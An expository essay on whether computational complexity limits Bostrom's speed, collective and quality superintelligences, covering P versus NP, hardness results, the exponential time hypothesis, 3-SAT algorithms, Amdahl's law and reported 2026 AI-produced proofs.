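# Faster, more numerous and smarter AI minds under the limits of computational complexity

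## Three ways to surpass human intelligence, and what a hardness result says

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across most kinds of intellectual work. The standard treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and people who argue about the future of artificial intelligence still largely use his vocabulary. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory solving a problem takes. Its most famous results concern problems that seem to have no efficient method of solution. These results cover every possible method, including any a superintelligence might devise, so some writers argue that mathematics limits what an AI could do.

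Bostrom describes three ways an AI could surpass humans. It could think as humans do but faster, run as many copies that work together, or think in ways no human can match. Complexity theory may mainly constrain smarter minds, with little effect on faster or more numerous ones. Whether it does depends on how Bostrom defines the three forms and on what a hardness result establishes, which is much less than people tend to suppose.

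### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The thesis need not contain anything that a good human student couldn't produce with more time.

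A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Firms, universities and countries are weak versions, since they solve problems that no single member could. Bostrom's threshold is high enough that neither a 50% larger world population nor a better format for scientific conferences would meet it. With AI, the smaller minds could be copies of one program, which is a cheaper way to grow a workforce than any firm has had.

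A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of these animals has abstract science. He concludes that the human advantage owes much to particular features of the human brain, and a quality superintelligence would be to humans roughly what humans are to chimpanzees.

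*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the three ways with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The notes also question whether the collective form belongs on the list, since having more minds looks more like a means of getting work done faster or better than a separate way of being intelligent. They describe quality as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do *in practice*. That qualification matters because a patient human with enough paper could in principle follow the steps of any computer program. For this reason, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion of the chapter, raises the question whether quality is anything more than speed.

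### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom uses "direct reach" for what a form of superintelligence can do itself, and "indirect reach" for what it can do by first building another form. He holds that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. A fast mind could spend subjective centuries designing a smarter one. A large collective could divide up the same research, and a smarter mind could presumably work out how to build faster hardware and fill it with copies of itself. Bostrom says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if humans eventually build some form of superintelligence, though he expects any of the three forms to create the others much sooner than humans create the first.

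The claim includes no timetable, and arguments about AI often depend on timing. Successor minds would also still be bound by any true hardness result. If no efficient method exists for a problem, they will not have one either, whoever built them.

Bostrom sees no definite ranking of the three by direct reach, because much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how smart the smart one is. Other things being equal, he expects speed to help on tasks with many sequential steps, and numbers to help on tasks that split into parts or call for many different skills. The reading-group notes give the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. The notes conclude from this and similar considerations that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective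 could, at least as well, except possibly where a group benefits from the variety of its members.

Bostrom considers quality superintelligence "in some vague sense" the most capable form, because there may be problems that only it can solve. He speculates that these include certain scientific breakthroughs, some kinds of strategy and art, and perhaps the old problems of philosophy. It is hard to see how he could do more than speculate. Nobody can prove that a million ordinary philosophers would fail where one better philosopher would succeed, since nobody can define the task precisely. Complexity theory is attractive here because its problems have exact definitions, and one can sometimes prove results that apply to every possible solver.

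### Measuring difficulty by growth

A van driver has to visit n cities, each once, and return home by the shortest route. A particular map is an *instance* of this problem, and the instance size, meaning the length of the input, is roughly the number of cities. Seconds are a poor measure of how difficult the problem is because they depend on the machine and, as t3n's *P vs. NP* (2022) points out, on the size of the instance, since a list of a thousand items takes longer to sort than a list of a hundred. Computer scientists therefore count the steps a method takes and ask how that count grows with n.

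A driver with no better method can try every tour. With the starting city fixed, there are (n − 1)! orders for visiting the other cities. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. The table compares this growth with two slower rates, n³ and 2ⁿ, for a computer that performs a billion steps a second, generously assuming that it can measure a tour in one step.

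| Cities (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Every tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 1.9 years |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second | 140 trillion years |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years | about 10⁶³ years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years | about 10¹³⁹ years |

The n³ column shows *polynomial* growth, where the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. The 2ⁿ column shows *exponential* growth, where each added city doubles the number of steps. By convention, a method is called efficient if its running time is polynomial. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient method.

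The right-hand column measures only one bad method, so it doesn't show how hard route planning is. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a way of building long tours out of the best short ones, which takes roughly n²·2ⁿ steps and would solve the 30-city map in about a quarter of an hour. The number of possible solutions proves very little about how hard a problem is. A road builder who wants to connect all the cities on the same map by the cheapest network of roads, with no need for a round trip, has a problem that looks just as hard and also has an enormous number of possible solutions, yet this problem (the minimum spanning tree) is in P. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song have a new method for it whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input, and that the main ideas came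 from an AI model.

### Finding an answer and checking one

To compare problems, complexity theorists prefer yes-or-no questions, so the driver now asks whether there is a tour of at most 2,000 kilometres. Finding such a tour may take a lot of work, but checking one is easy. Given a proposed tour, she confirms that each city appears once, adds up the distances and compares the total with 2,000. For a hundred cities, this takes a hundred additions. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) illustrates the same difference with the standard example of Sudoku, where a puzzle can take an evening to fill in and a few seconds to check.

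NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving it again. Popular accounts, including t3n's, are therefore wrong when they describe NP as the class of hard problems, as they often do. A problem known to be in NP may also later prove to be in P. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it was in P.

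The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If P ≠ NP, some problems have answers that are easy to check but no efficient method for finding them.

A *reduction* quickly translates one problem into another, so that solving the second also solves the first. For example, satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A quick procedure turns any such formula into a map and a distance limit, such that a tour within the limit exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. An efficient route planner could therefore solve satisfiability efficiently too. Every problem in NP can be translated into the route problem in a similar way. A problem with this property is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method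 for it would yield an efficient method for everything in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is *NP-complete*.

The driver's original task, finding the shortest tour, is NP-hard, and even a proposed answer is probably not easy to check. A tour of 1,950 kilometres proves that 2,000 is achievable, but doesn't show whether 1,940 is. Grand claims about AI often involve a machine finding the *best* plan, which a verifier might have trouble recognising even after seeing it.

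A *hardness result* is a proof, usually resting on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, that no algorithm solves every instance of a problem efficiently. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, emphasizes how general these results are. They do not depend on the particular machine or the method used to attack the problem, so the solver's cleverness makes no difference. Adams thinks this gives debates about AI a firmer basis than the word "intelligence", which has no agreed technical meaning. He is right about the generality, because a superintelligence running on anything like a present-day computer executes some algorithm, and a theorem about all algorithms applies to that one.

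A *lower bound* is related to a hardness result but more precise. It states the least time or memory that any algorithm for a problem must use as instances grow. Even an easy problem can have one. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices) takes about n³ steps by the school method, and mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a proof, announced by OpenAI in November 2026, that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. The company had already found a method that achieves this exponent. If the proof holds, matrix multiplication remains an easy problem, but even a smarter mind could not find a method with a lower exponent.

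Hard problems differ from *undecidable* ones, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that telling whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop is undecidable. Route planning is decidable, since trying every tour always works eventually, and the only obstacle is time.

### What a hardness result leaves open

The generality that Adams admires comes at a price, because a statement about all algorithms has to be rather weak in other respects.

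A hardness result describes how running time grows with the size of the problem. The driver's own map of 30 cities can be easy even though the general problem is NP-hard, and the Held–Karp method can solve it in minutes. Even if P ≠ NP were proved, a fast program could logically still exist for every map of up to a million cities, as long as it failed on some larger ones. Likewise, an algorithm can run in polynomial time and still be useless, as one with a running time of n¹⁰⁰ would be. Adams writes that a proof of P = NP would break all practical cryptography. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, was more careful, telling Axios that it would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

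The result also usually concerns the *worst case*. It means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance correctly, which can be true even if only some instances are hard. If the driver's cities lie on a circle, for example, the shortest tour follows the circle and is easy to find. The NP-hardness of route planning does not settle the average-case question of how often the instances that matter in practice are hard.

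The hardness result also concerns exact answers, but most drivers would happily accept a tour two per cent longer than the shortest. Allowing approximate answers makes some NP-hard problems easy, but not others. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 would confirm that many optimisation problems stay NP-hard even for approximate answers of a certain quality.

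Finally, the result often rests on an unproved conjecture, P ≠ NP. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* describes it as the dominant view among computer scientists, and Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, put his own confidence at 96 per cent on 24 November 2026. He had earlier lowered it from 97 to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger conjecture that satisfiability needs time exponential in the number of variables. P ≠ NP requires only that the time grow faster than any polynomial. A running time can meet that condition and still fall well short of exponential, so it is no longer safe to assume, as many people did, that an NP-hard problem must take something like the time in the table's 2ⁿ column.

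He went back up a point after the same two companies released a pair of proofs, on 23 November, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is found by choosing one entry from each row, never using a column twice, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products over all possible choices. The *determinant* is the same sum with some of the signs changed, and it is easy to compute. VP ≠ VNP states that the permanent is not easy to compute using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic's version shows that a table with n rows requires at least about n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3) steps, which is only just more than polynomial because the exponent grows so slowly with n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true number could be anywhere in the very wide gap between the two.

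Researchers disagree about how much this bears on P ≠ NP itself. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that proving VP ≠ VNP does not settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, which leaves far more room for shortcuts than addition and multiplication do. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks that proving P ≠ NP still requires new mathematical methods, as 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. In June, a post on the research blog Computational Complexity (2026) ruled out a proof within the writer's lifetime, by human or machine. Since then, AI systems have produced several results that specialists had thought equally remote, and by late November Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). According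 to the same article, Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof had passed three independent proof-checking programs, but human mathematicians had not yet fully reviewed it. Such checks make an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they intended.

A proof of P ≠ NP would remove the dependence on that conjecture but leave the other qualifications in place. For example, much of the encryption in use could still be broken even if P ≠ NP is true. It relies on particular problems, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors, that nobody has shown to be NP-hard, and a cipher is secure only if *typical* instances are hard. Adams nevertheless cites cryptography as the model of a barrier that no intelligence can overcome, on the grounds that serious people are mostly unworried about AI breaking it. Axios quotes Aaronson as "virtually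 certain" that AI laboratories are holding back cryptographic discoveries, although RMF24 found no public confirmation that any model has broken a widely used algorithm.

### From hard problems to claims about AI

Adams concludes from the theorems that superintelligent machines will probably be limited by hard problems, much as humans are. That may well be true of some abilities people fear or hope these machines will have. An AI that finds the exact best route through any ten thousand cities, or the provably best move in every conflict, would have to overcome results of the kind described above. But the emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon wouldn't have to, because humans already write theses without solving any NP-hard problem in the general case. A faster mind or a building full of copies could do the same work in the same imperfect way.

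So the existence of hard problems does not settle much until we know what a given prediction about AI requires. Some predictions may require solving a hard problem, while others may require only work that humans can already do, done sooner or in greater volume.

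## What speed, copies and better methods each buy on easy and hard problems

How long a piece of work takes depends on how many steps the method needs, how quickly each worker gets through them, and how many workers share them. As an illustration, one can write this as

time = f(n) / (s × p)

where f(n) is the number of steps the method needs on an instance of size n, s is the speed of each worker, and p is the number of copies. The formula assumes that the copies can divide the work perfectly, which real tasks rarely allow. A speed superintelligence has a large s and a collective superintelligence a large p. Neither change does anything to f, which falls only when someone finds a better method, and finding methods that have escaped everyone else is what one would expect of a quality superintelligence. (A fast mind might find one too, after subjective centuries of looking. It would then have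 lowered f as well as raising s.)

A lower bound constrains quality by setting a minimum for f that holds for every value of s and p. Easy problems have lower bounds too. According to Root.cz, OpenAI presented a new method in November 2026 for the Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. It needs roughly n·√(log n) steps, where the standard method needs n·log n. For a signal with a million samples, that would be about 4.5 times fewer steps if the hidden constants were the same. OpenAI also presented a matching lower bound for circuits that compute only by adding numbers and multiplying them by constants. If that proof holds, no mind restricted to those operations can improve on the new method by more than a constant factor.

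### A million times faster, with a million copies

Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second and has about a quarter of an hour, enough for a trillion steps. The table gives the largest instance it can solve in that time.

| | f = n³ | f = 2ⁿ | f = 1.307ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 10,000 | 39 | 103 |
| A million times faster, or a million copies | 1,000,000 | 59 | 154 |
| A million times faster and a million copies | 100,000,000 | 79 | 206 |

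With f = n³, a millionfold speed-up multiplies the solvable size by 100, the cube root of a million. With f = 2ⁿ, each extra unit of size doubles the work. A million is about 2²⁰, so the same speed-up adds about 20 to the solvable size. Running a million copies as well adds about 20 more.

More computing power also helps the van driver little. If she tries every tour, the original computer can handle 16 cities in the quarter of an hour. A computer a million times faster can handle 20, and a million copies of that faster computer can handle 25. The Held–Karp method, which dates from 1962, can handle 30 on the original computer, so it helps her more than a trillionfold increase in computing power.

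Faster or more numerous minds still have to get through f(n) steps, so the bounds on f limit them too. When f is exponential, dividing it by a million barely increases the problem size they can handle. The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses this to argue that runaway growth in machine intelligence may never happen, writing in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity." If computers doubled in speed every two years, the solvable size for f = 2ⁿ would grow by one unit every two years. A driver who tries every tour and has reached 30 cities would wait about ten years to add another, because the extra city multiplies the work by 30.

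The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the hardness of problems does not imply that AI will be weak. It rejects, for example, the premise that the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It notes that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as those from careful programming and specialised chips, and that a powerful agent can also buy more computers. It suggests that such advantages might double the input size an agent can handle or multiply it by ten.

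That is right for f = n³, where a thousandfold advantage makes the solvable size ten times larger. For f = 2ⁿ, doubling the solvable size from 39 to 78 takes about half a trillion times as much computing, and a thousandfold advantage adds only 10 to the size. So the premise holds for problems that really take exponential time. The essay also makes other objections that do not depend on hardware, such as that a slightly better answer can have large consequences.

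### The same work sooner

The table shows how much larger a solvable problem can be. If the problem stays the same size, the time falls by the full factor of s × p, whatever f is. Searching through 2³⁹ possibilities takes the original computer about nine minutes and a machine a million times faster about half a millisecond.

This is why many arguments from speed and copies are unaffected by hardness results. Nobody knows what f is for writing a PhD thesis, or whether the task has a sensible f, but Bostrom's emulation would still do a student's four years of work in three and a half hours. Similarly, a million copies can do a million ordinary jobs at once even if none of them could do a job twice as complicated.

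These arguments hold only if the work stays roughly the size that humans can already manage. That is less obvious for research, where each discovery may make the next one harder. Walsh cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that a deeper understanding of natural systems requires ever more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. If Allen is right, a fast AI researcher soon finishes the problems of today's size and moves on to larger ones, where it matters a great deal whether f grows like n³ or like 2ⁿ.

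### Better methods for 3-SAT

The right-hand column of the table comes from a real problem, 3-SAT. This is the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions that each mention at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". It is NP-complete, and the obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ assignments of true or false to the n variables.

In 1998, Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane published a considerably better method. It goes through the variables in random order. If a few of the conditions already force a variable's value, the program uses that value, and otherwise it flips a coin. On the hardest formulas it has to get about 39 coin flips right for every 100 variables, so it repeats the whole run about 2^(0.39n) times, or about 1.307ⁿ.

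Researchers took some time to prove that the method is this good. Hertli's *Breaking the PPSZ Barrier for Unique 3-SAT* (2013) gives the original guarantee as 1.364ⁿ. Other algorithms then had better proven bounds, until Hertli's *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011) lowered the best bound from 1.32065ⁿ to 1.30704ⁿ, mostly by analysing a slightly modified version of the 1998 method more carefully. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (2026) continues this work. A proven running time is only an upper limit on f, so an existing program may be faster than anyone has shown.

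Cutting the number of steps from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ multiplies the solvable size by about 2.6, from 39 variables to 103. For a formula with 100 variables, it reduces the time from 40 trillion years to about seven minutes, if one generously counts each random run as a single step. No realistic increase in speed or the number of copies would have the same effect.

The better method also makes hardware more valuable. A millionfold speed-up adds 20 variables under 2ⁿ but about 52 under 1.307ⁿ, where each extra variable adds less than a third to the work. Copies also help, because the random runs are independent and a million machines can share them. In this model, an improvement in f raises the return on s and p, although comparisons of the three forms of superintelligence tend to treat them as alternatives.

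### The exponential time hypothesis

Such improvements may have a limit. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which most researchers accepted for a long time. It holds that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in 2^(εn) time. Since 2^(εn) equals cⁿ with c = 2^ε, the hypothesis implies that no method can get the base below some fixed number larger than 1.

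If the base can't fall below some value greater than 1, better methods can increase the solvable size only by a limited factor. Compared with trying every assignment, a method with base 1.1 would multiply the solvable size by about 7, and one with base 1.01 by about 70. If ETH is true, this multiplier can never exceed some fixed but unknown number. P ≠ NP alone implies no such limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this conjecture with algorithms they announced on 26 October 2026. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), both run in 2 to the power of some constant times n·(log log n)/√(log n). The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive ε, the exponent is smaller than εn when the formula is large enough. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

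*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle of three switches and two rules. At least one of switches 1 and 2 must be on, and at least one of switches 2 and 3 must be on. Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. If the rules shared no switch, one could count the good settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts, which takes much less computation than trying all combinations when there are many switches. Since both rules use switch 2, the method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3.

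At T = 0 the puzzle is the original one. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Between these points the result follows a straight line, 5 − 2T. The value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1 are therefore enough to calculate the correct answer at T = 0, which is 5, without solving the unsplit puzzle. Larger puzzles give curves instead of straight lines, and the method has to calculate values and slopes at several settings of T. Most of OpenAI's proof deals with keeping the amount of computation below 2ⁿ. The company's best bound comes from a different technique in an appendix.

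None of this helps anyone solve a 3-SAT formula today. OpenAI did not state the constant in the exponent, so Dias and Lima calculated the implications of several values. If it is 2, the general guarantee beats trying every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10³² variables. If it is 3, the threshold is about 10¹²⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For formulas with at most a few conditions per variable, they traced the actual constants through the appendix and found that the guarantee is no better than 2ⁿ until the number of variables and conditions, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

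Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version overtakes the best older methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also argues that no algorithm of the same general design can overtake them below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The paper is a preprint he wrote with Anthropic's Claude models, so these figures need independent checking, but only an enormous error would change the practical conclusion. The table's right-hand column still holds for any formula that would fit in a computer.

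Experts have also not finished checking the refutations. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. Williams told AFP that the finding is "still a theoretical result" but could make computing much more efficient in many areas (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a proof-checking program has verified a version of OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the results as claims.

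Brunner and colleagues regard ETH as refuted and propose replacing it with an older, weaker conjecture. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990, holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it because they reduce the exponent by less than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds derived from ETH still hold under the weaker conjecture, with a tiny loss in the exponent. For a driver visiting cities on a flat map with straight roads between them, ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents of n^(1/2−ε).

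If the older conjecture failed too, speed and copies could become much more useful. Suppose someone found a method for 3-SAT with f = 2^(√n) and no large hidden constants. The original computer could solve formulas with about 1,590 variables in a quarter of an hour. A millionfold speed-up would raise this to about 3,580, and adding a million copies would raise it to about 6,360. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none can exist.

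### Work that does not divide

So far the copies have divided their work perfectly, and some computations come close to this. Eurasia Review recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and how researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter one existed. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine, but they spread it over many machines and finished within fourteen months of Helsgaun's discovery. (This map was also far easier than the worst case, for which the Held–Karp step count would have more than 7,500 digits.)

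Most projects include some work that extra workers cannot share. The serial fraction is the share of a task that one cannot divide among workers or speed up by the change in question. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 how severely it limits the benefit of adding processors. If the serial fraction is σ and everything else goes k times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

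1 / (σ + (1 − σ)/k)

However large k becomes, this can never exceed 1/σ.

Suppose a project takes one worker 20 days, of which 19 days of work divide perfectly and one day does not divide at all, a serial fraction of 5%. Ten copies finish it about 6.9 times as fast as one worker, and a hundred copies about 16.8 times as fast. A thousand copies cut the 19 days to less than half an hour, but the other day's work takes as long as before, so the speedup is only 19.6. With a million copies it is just under 20, which is the limit. The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory where AI does 95% of the research work almost instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old pace.

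Amdahl's law also limits the gains from speed, but often with a different serial fraction. If the undivided day is a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, a faster mind shortens it but more copies do not. Complexity theorists suspect that even some easy problems are inherently sequential. If the day is spent waiting for a chemical reaction, a faster mind does not shorten it either. A task's serial fraction therefore depends on whether speed or the number of copies is being increased.

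The gains in the table would be much smaller if 5% of the work were serial. A million copies would then work less than 20 times as fast as one, which multiplies the solvable size by about 2.7 instead of 100 when f = n³, and adds about 4 instead of 20 when f = 2ⁿ. A search through all the assignments of a formula has a far smaller serial fraction, because copying out the formula and collecting the answers takes a tiny share of the time, and that share shrinks as the search grows. Even so, a million copies let it handle only about 20 more variables. An ordinary research project is small enough for its workers to get the full benefit of any speed-up, but it usually has parts that can't be divided, such as meetings and experiments. A smarter mind might reduce the serial fraction itself, for instance by predicting from theory a result that others would need a month-long experiment to obtain.

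## Faster minds: what speed alone can and cannot do

In the formula time = f(n) / (s × p), a faster mind has a larger s and a smarter mind has a smaller f. Some people deny this distinction and think a smarter mind is just a faster one with more memory. If they are right, hardness results cannot constrain smarter minds more than faster ones, because the two would be the same.

### Is a smarter mind just a faster one?

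The argument starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes one symbol at a time on a strip of paper by following a fixed table of rules, and as far as anyone knows, it can compute anything that any other machine can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules. Several readers debate this point below the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*.

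The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, accepts the argument. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reasons that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can" (an AGI is an AI with general, human-like intelligence), limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalise. In his earlier book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that people lack something no automation could supply, Deutsch thinks he is in effect appealing to the supernatural.

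Applying complexity theory to minds assumes that thinking is a kind of computation. It is less obvious that a person can carry out any computation, because people make mistakes. One commenter in the reading group, who had emulated a Turing machine for a class, thought that even a massive team would find it hard. Another replied that someone who got 5% of the steps wrong could organise the work to withstand the errors. For example, she could do every step 27 times and keep the most common answer. The work would take longer, but if her mistakes are independent, the chance of even one wrong result in a billion steps would be below 1%.

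A person working at one step a second, without sleep, would need about 32 years to do what a computer running a billion steps a second does in one second. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) performs about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each fragment of a word it produces. At one step a second, the person would need more than 800,000 years to work out a hundred-word answer by hand.

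Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that such gaps are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. He also imagines a table that lists every conversation two people could have before one decides that the other is conscious, with a suitable reply to each remark. He allows them 10²⁰ bits, so the table is finite. A computer that looked up its replies there could converse as well as a person, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. If time and memory don't count, it is therefore trivially true that a computer can hold a human conversation and that a human can think whatever an AI can, but we can't infer from this what a real computer or a real person could do.

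Deutsch does count time and memory, but expects technology to remove the difference. He points out that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing, and that faster hardware will speed up human thought too. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers a person who keeps adding hardware to her brain. The biological part has a fixed capacity, so all the growth would be in the artificial part, which would eventually make the biological part unnecessary. If we still call the result a human being, then Deutsch's claim is about a future hybrid, and it offers little reassurance to people who face a smarter AI before they have been upgraded.

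### What the fast human would still lack

Even with equal speed and memory, the person would still need the right program. A commenter in the reading group imagines giving an extremely fast universal computer to a monkey, which wants unlimited bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them. The commenter suspects that humans would do better but would still be limited in choosing methods. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program that can pass for human in conversation might exist but take exponential time to find. If that were also true of minds much smarter than ours, a person could run such a mind's program by hand but might never discover it.

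Suppose the AI hands over its program. A beginner at chess who runs a modern chess program with pencil and paper will eventually play moves that would beat a grandmaster. If someone asks why she moved her bishop, she can only point to an enormous number of calculations. *Complexity no Bar to AI* has a similar example, an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies of notebooks. Perhaps the ant could understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and it is unclear how the ant would have learned to use them well.

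Speed would help the beginner somewhat. Aaronson notes that most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but can't quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. He suggests that much of what we call knowledge is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. By that standard, a beginner fast enough to run the program between moves does know how to play chess. She still couldn't explain her moves, and Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge. The theorem about universal computers shows that a human can *compute* whatever an AGI computes. To conclude that a human can also *think* whatever an AGI thinks, Deutsch needs a further claim, from the philosopher Karl Popper, that all thinking beings create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. That claim may be true, but it is a conjecture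 about minds that no theorem about computers implies.

Even minds that create knowledge in the same way could differ in how well they do it. Deutsch describes the pursuit of understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively, so much depends on which ideas a mind tries first. Aaronson gives an example in which humans have the advantage. Nobody can put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes without two of them sharing, and a person sees why at once. A satisfiability program given this problem as a logical formula may try arrangement after arrangement without ever finding the general reason. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time for such formulas, so running such a program faster would help very little.

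This suggests a way, proposed by another commenter in the reading group, to tell the two kinds of improvement apart. Extra speed reduces the time for every task smoothly, while better thinking can suddenly make a particular task much quicker. For example, replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n·log n looks from outside like a speed-up of about 100 times for n = 1,000 and about 50,000 times for n = 1,000,000. We can call a smarter mind a faster one, but no single value of s describes it. The bounds on f still apply to it.

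### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Hutter asks whether a faster mind is a smarter one. He imagines an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts on its environment, and compares what happens when the agent, the environment or both run faster.

| What runs faster | In the agent's own time | In the environment's time |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | No change | No change |
| Only the environment | Decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned | The agent seems slower and decides less intelligently |
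| Only the agent | Decisions are more carefully reasoned but less well informed | The agent decides more intelligently |

Hutter describes a simulated world whose inhabitants and surroundings speed up together. Only someone who can see a clock outside it can tell. The inhabitants' lives feel the same as before, except that the outside world appears to slow down and the people in it look slower, "but not dumber". So a society could do a million years' thinking in one outside year without any of its members feeling cleverer.

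The case that matters for a speed superintelligence is the one where only the agent runs faster. A weather forecaster who thinks a thousand times faster than normal and receives one set of measurements an hour would have about six weeks of her own time to study each set. Her forecasts would probably improve, since people rarely think through everything their data imply. But Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information.

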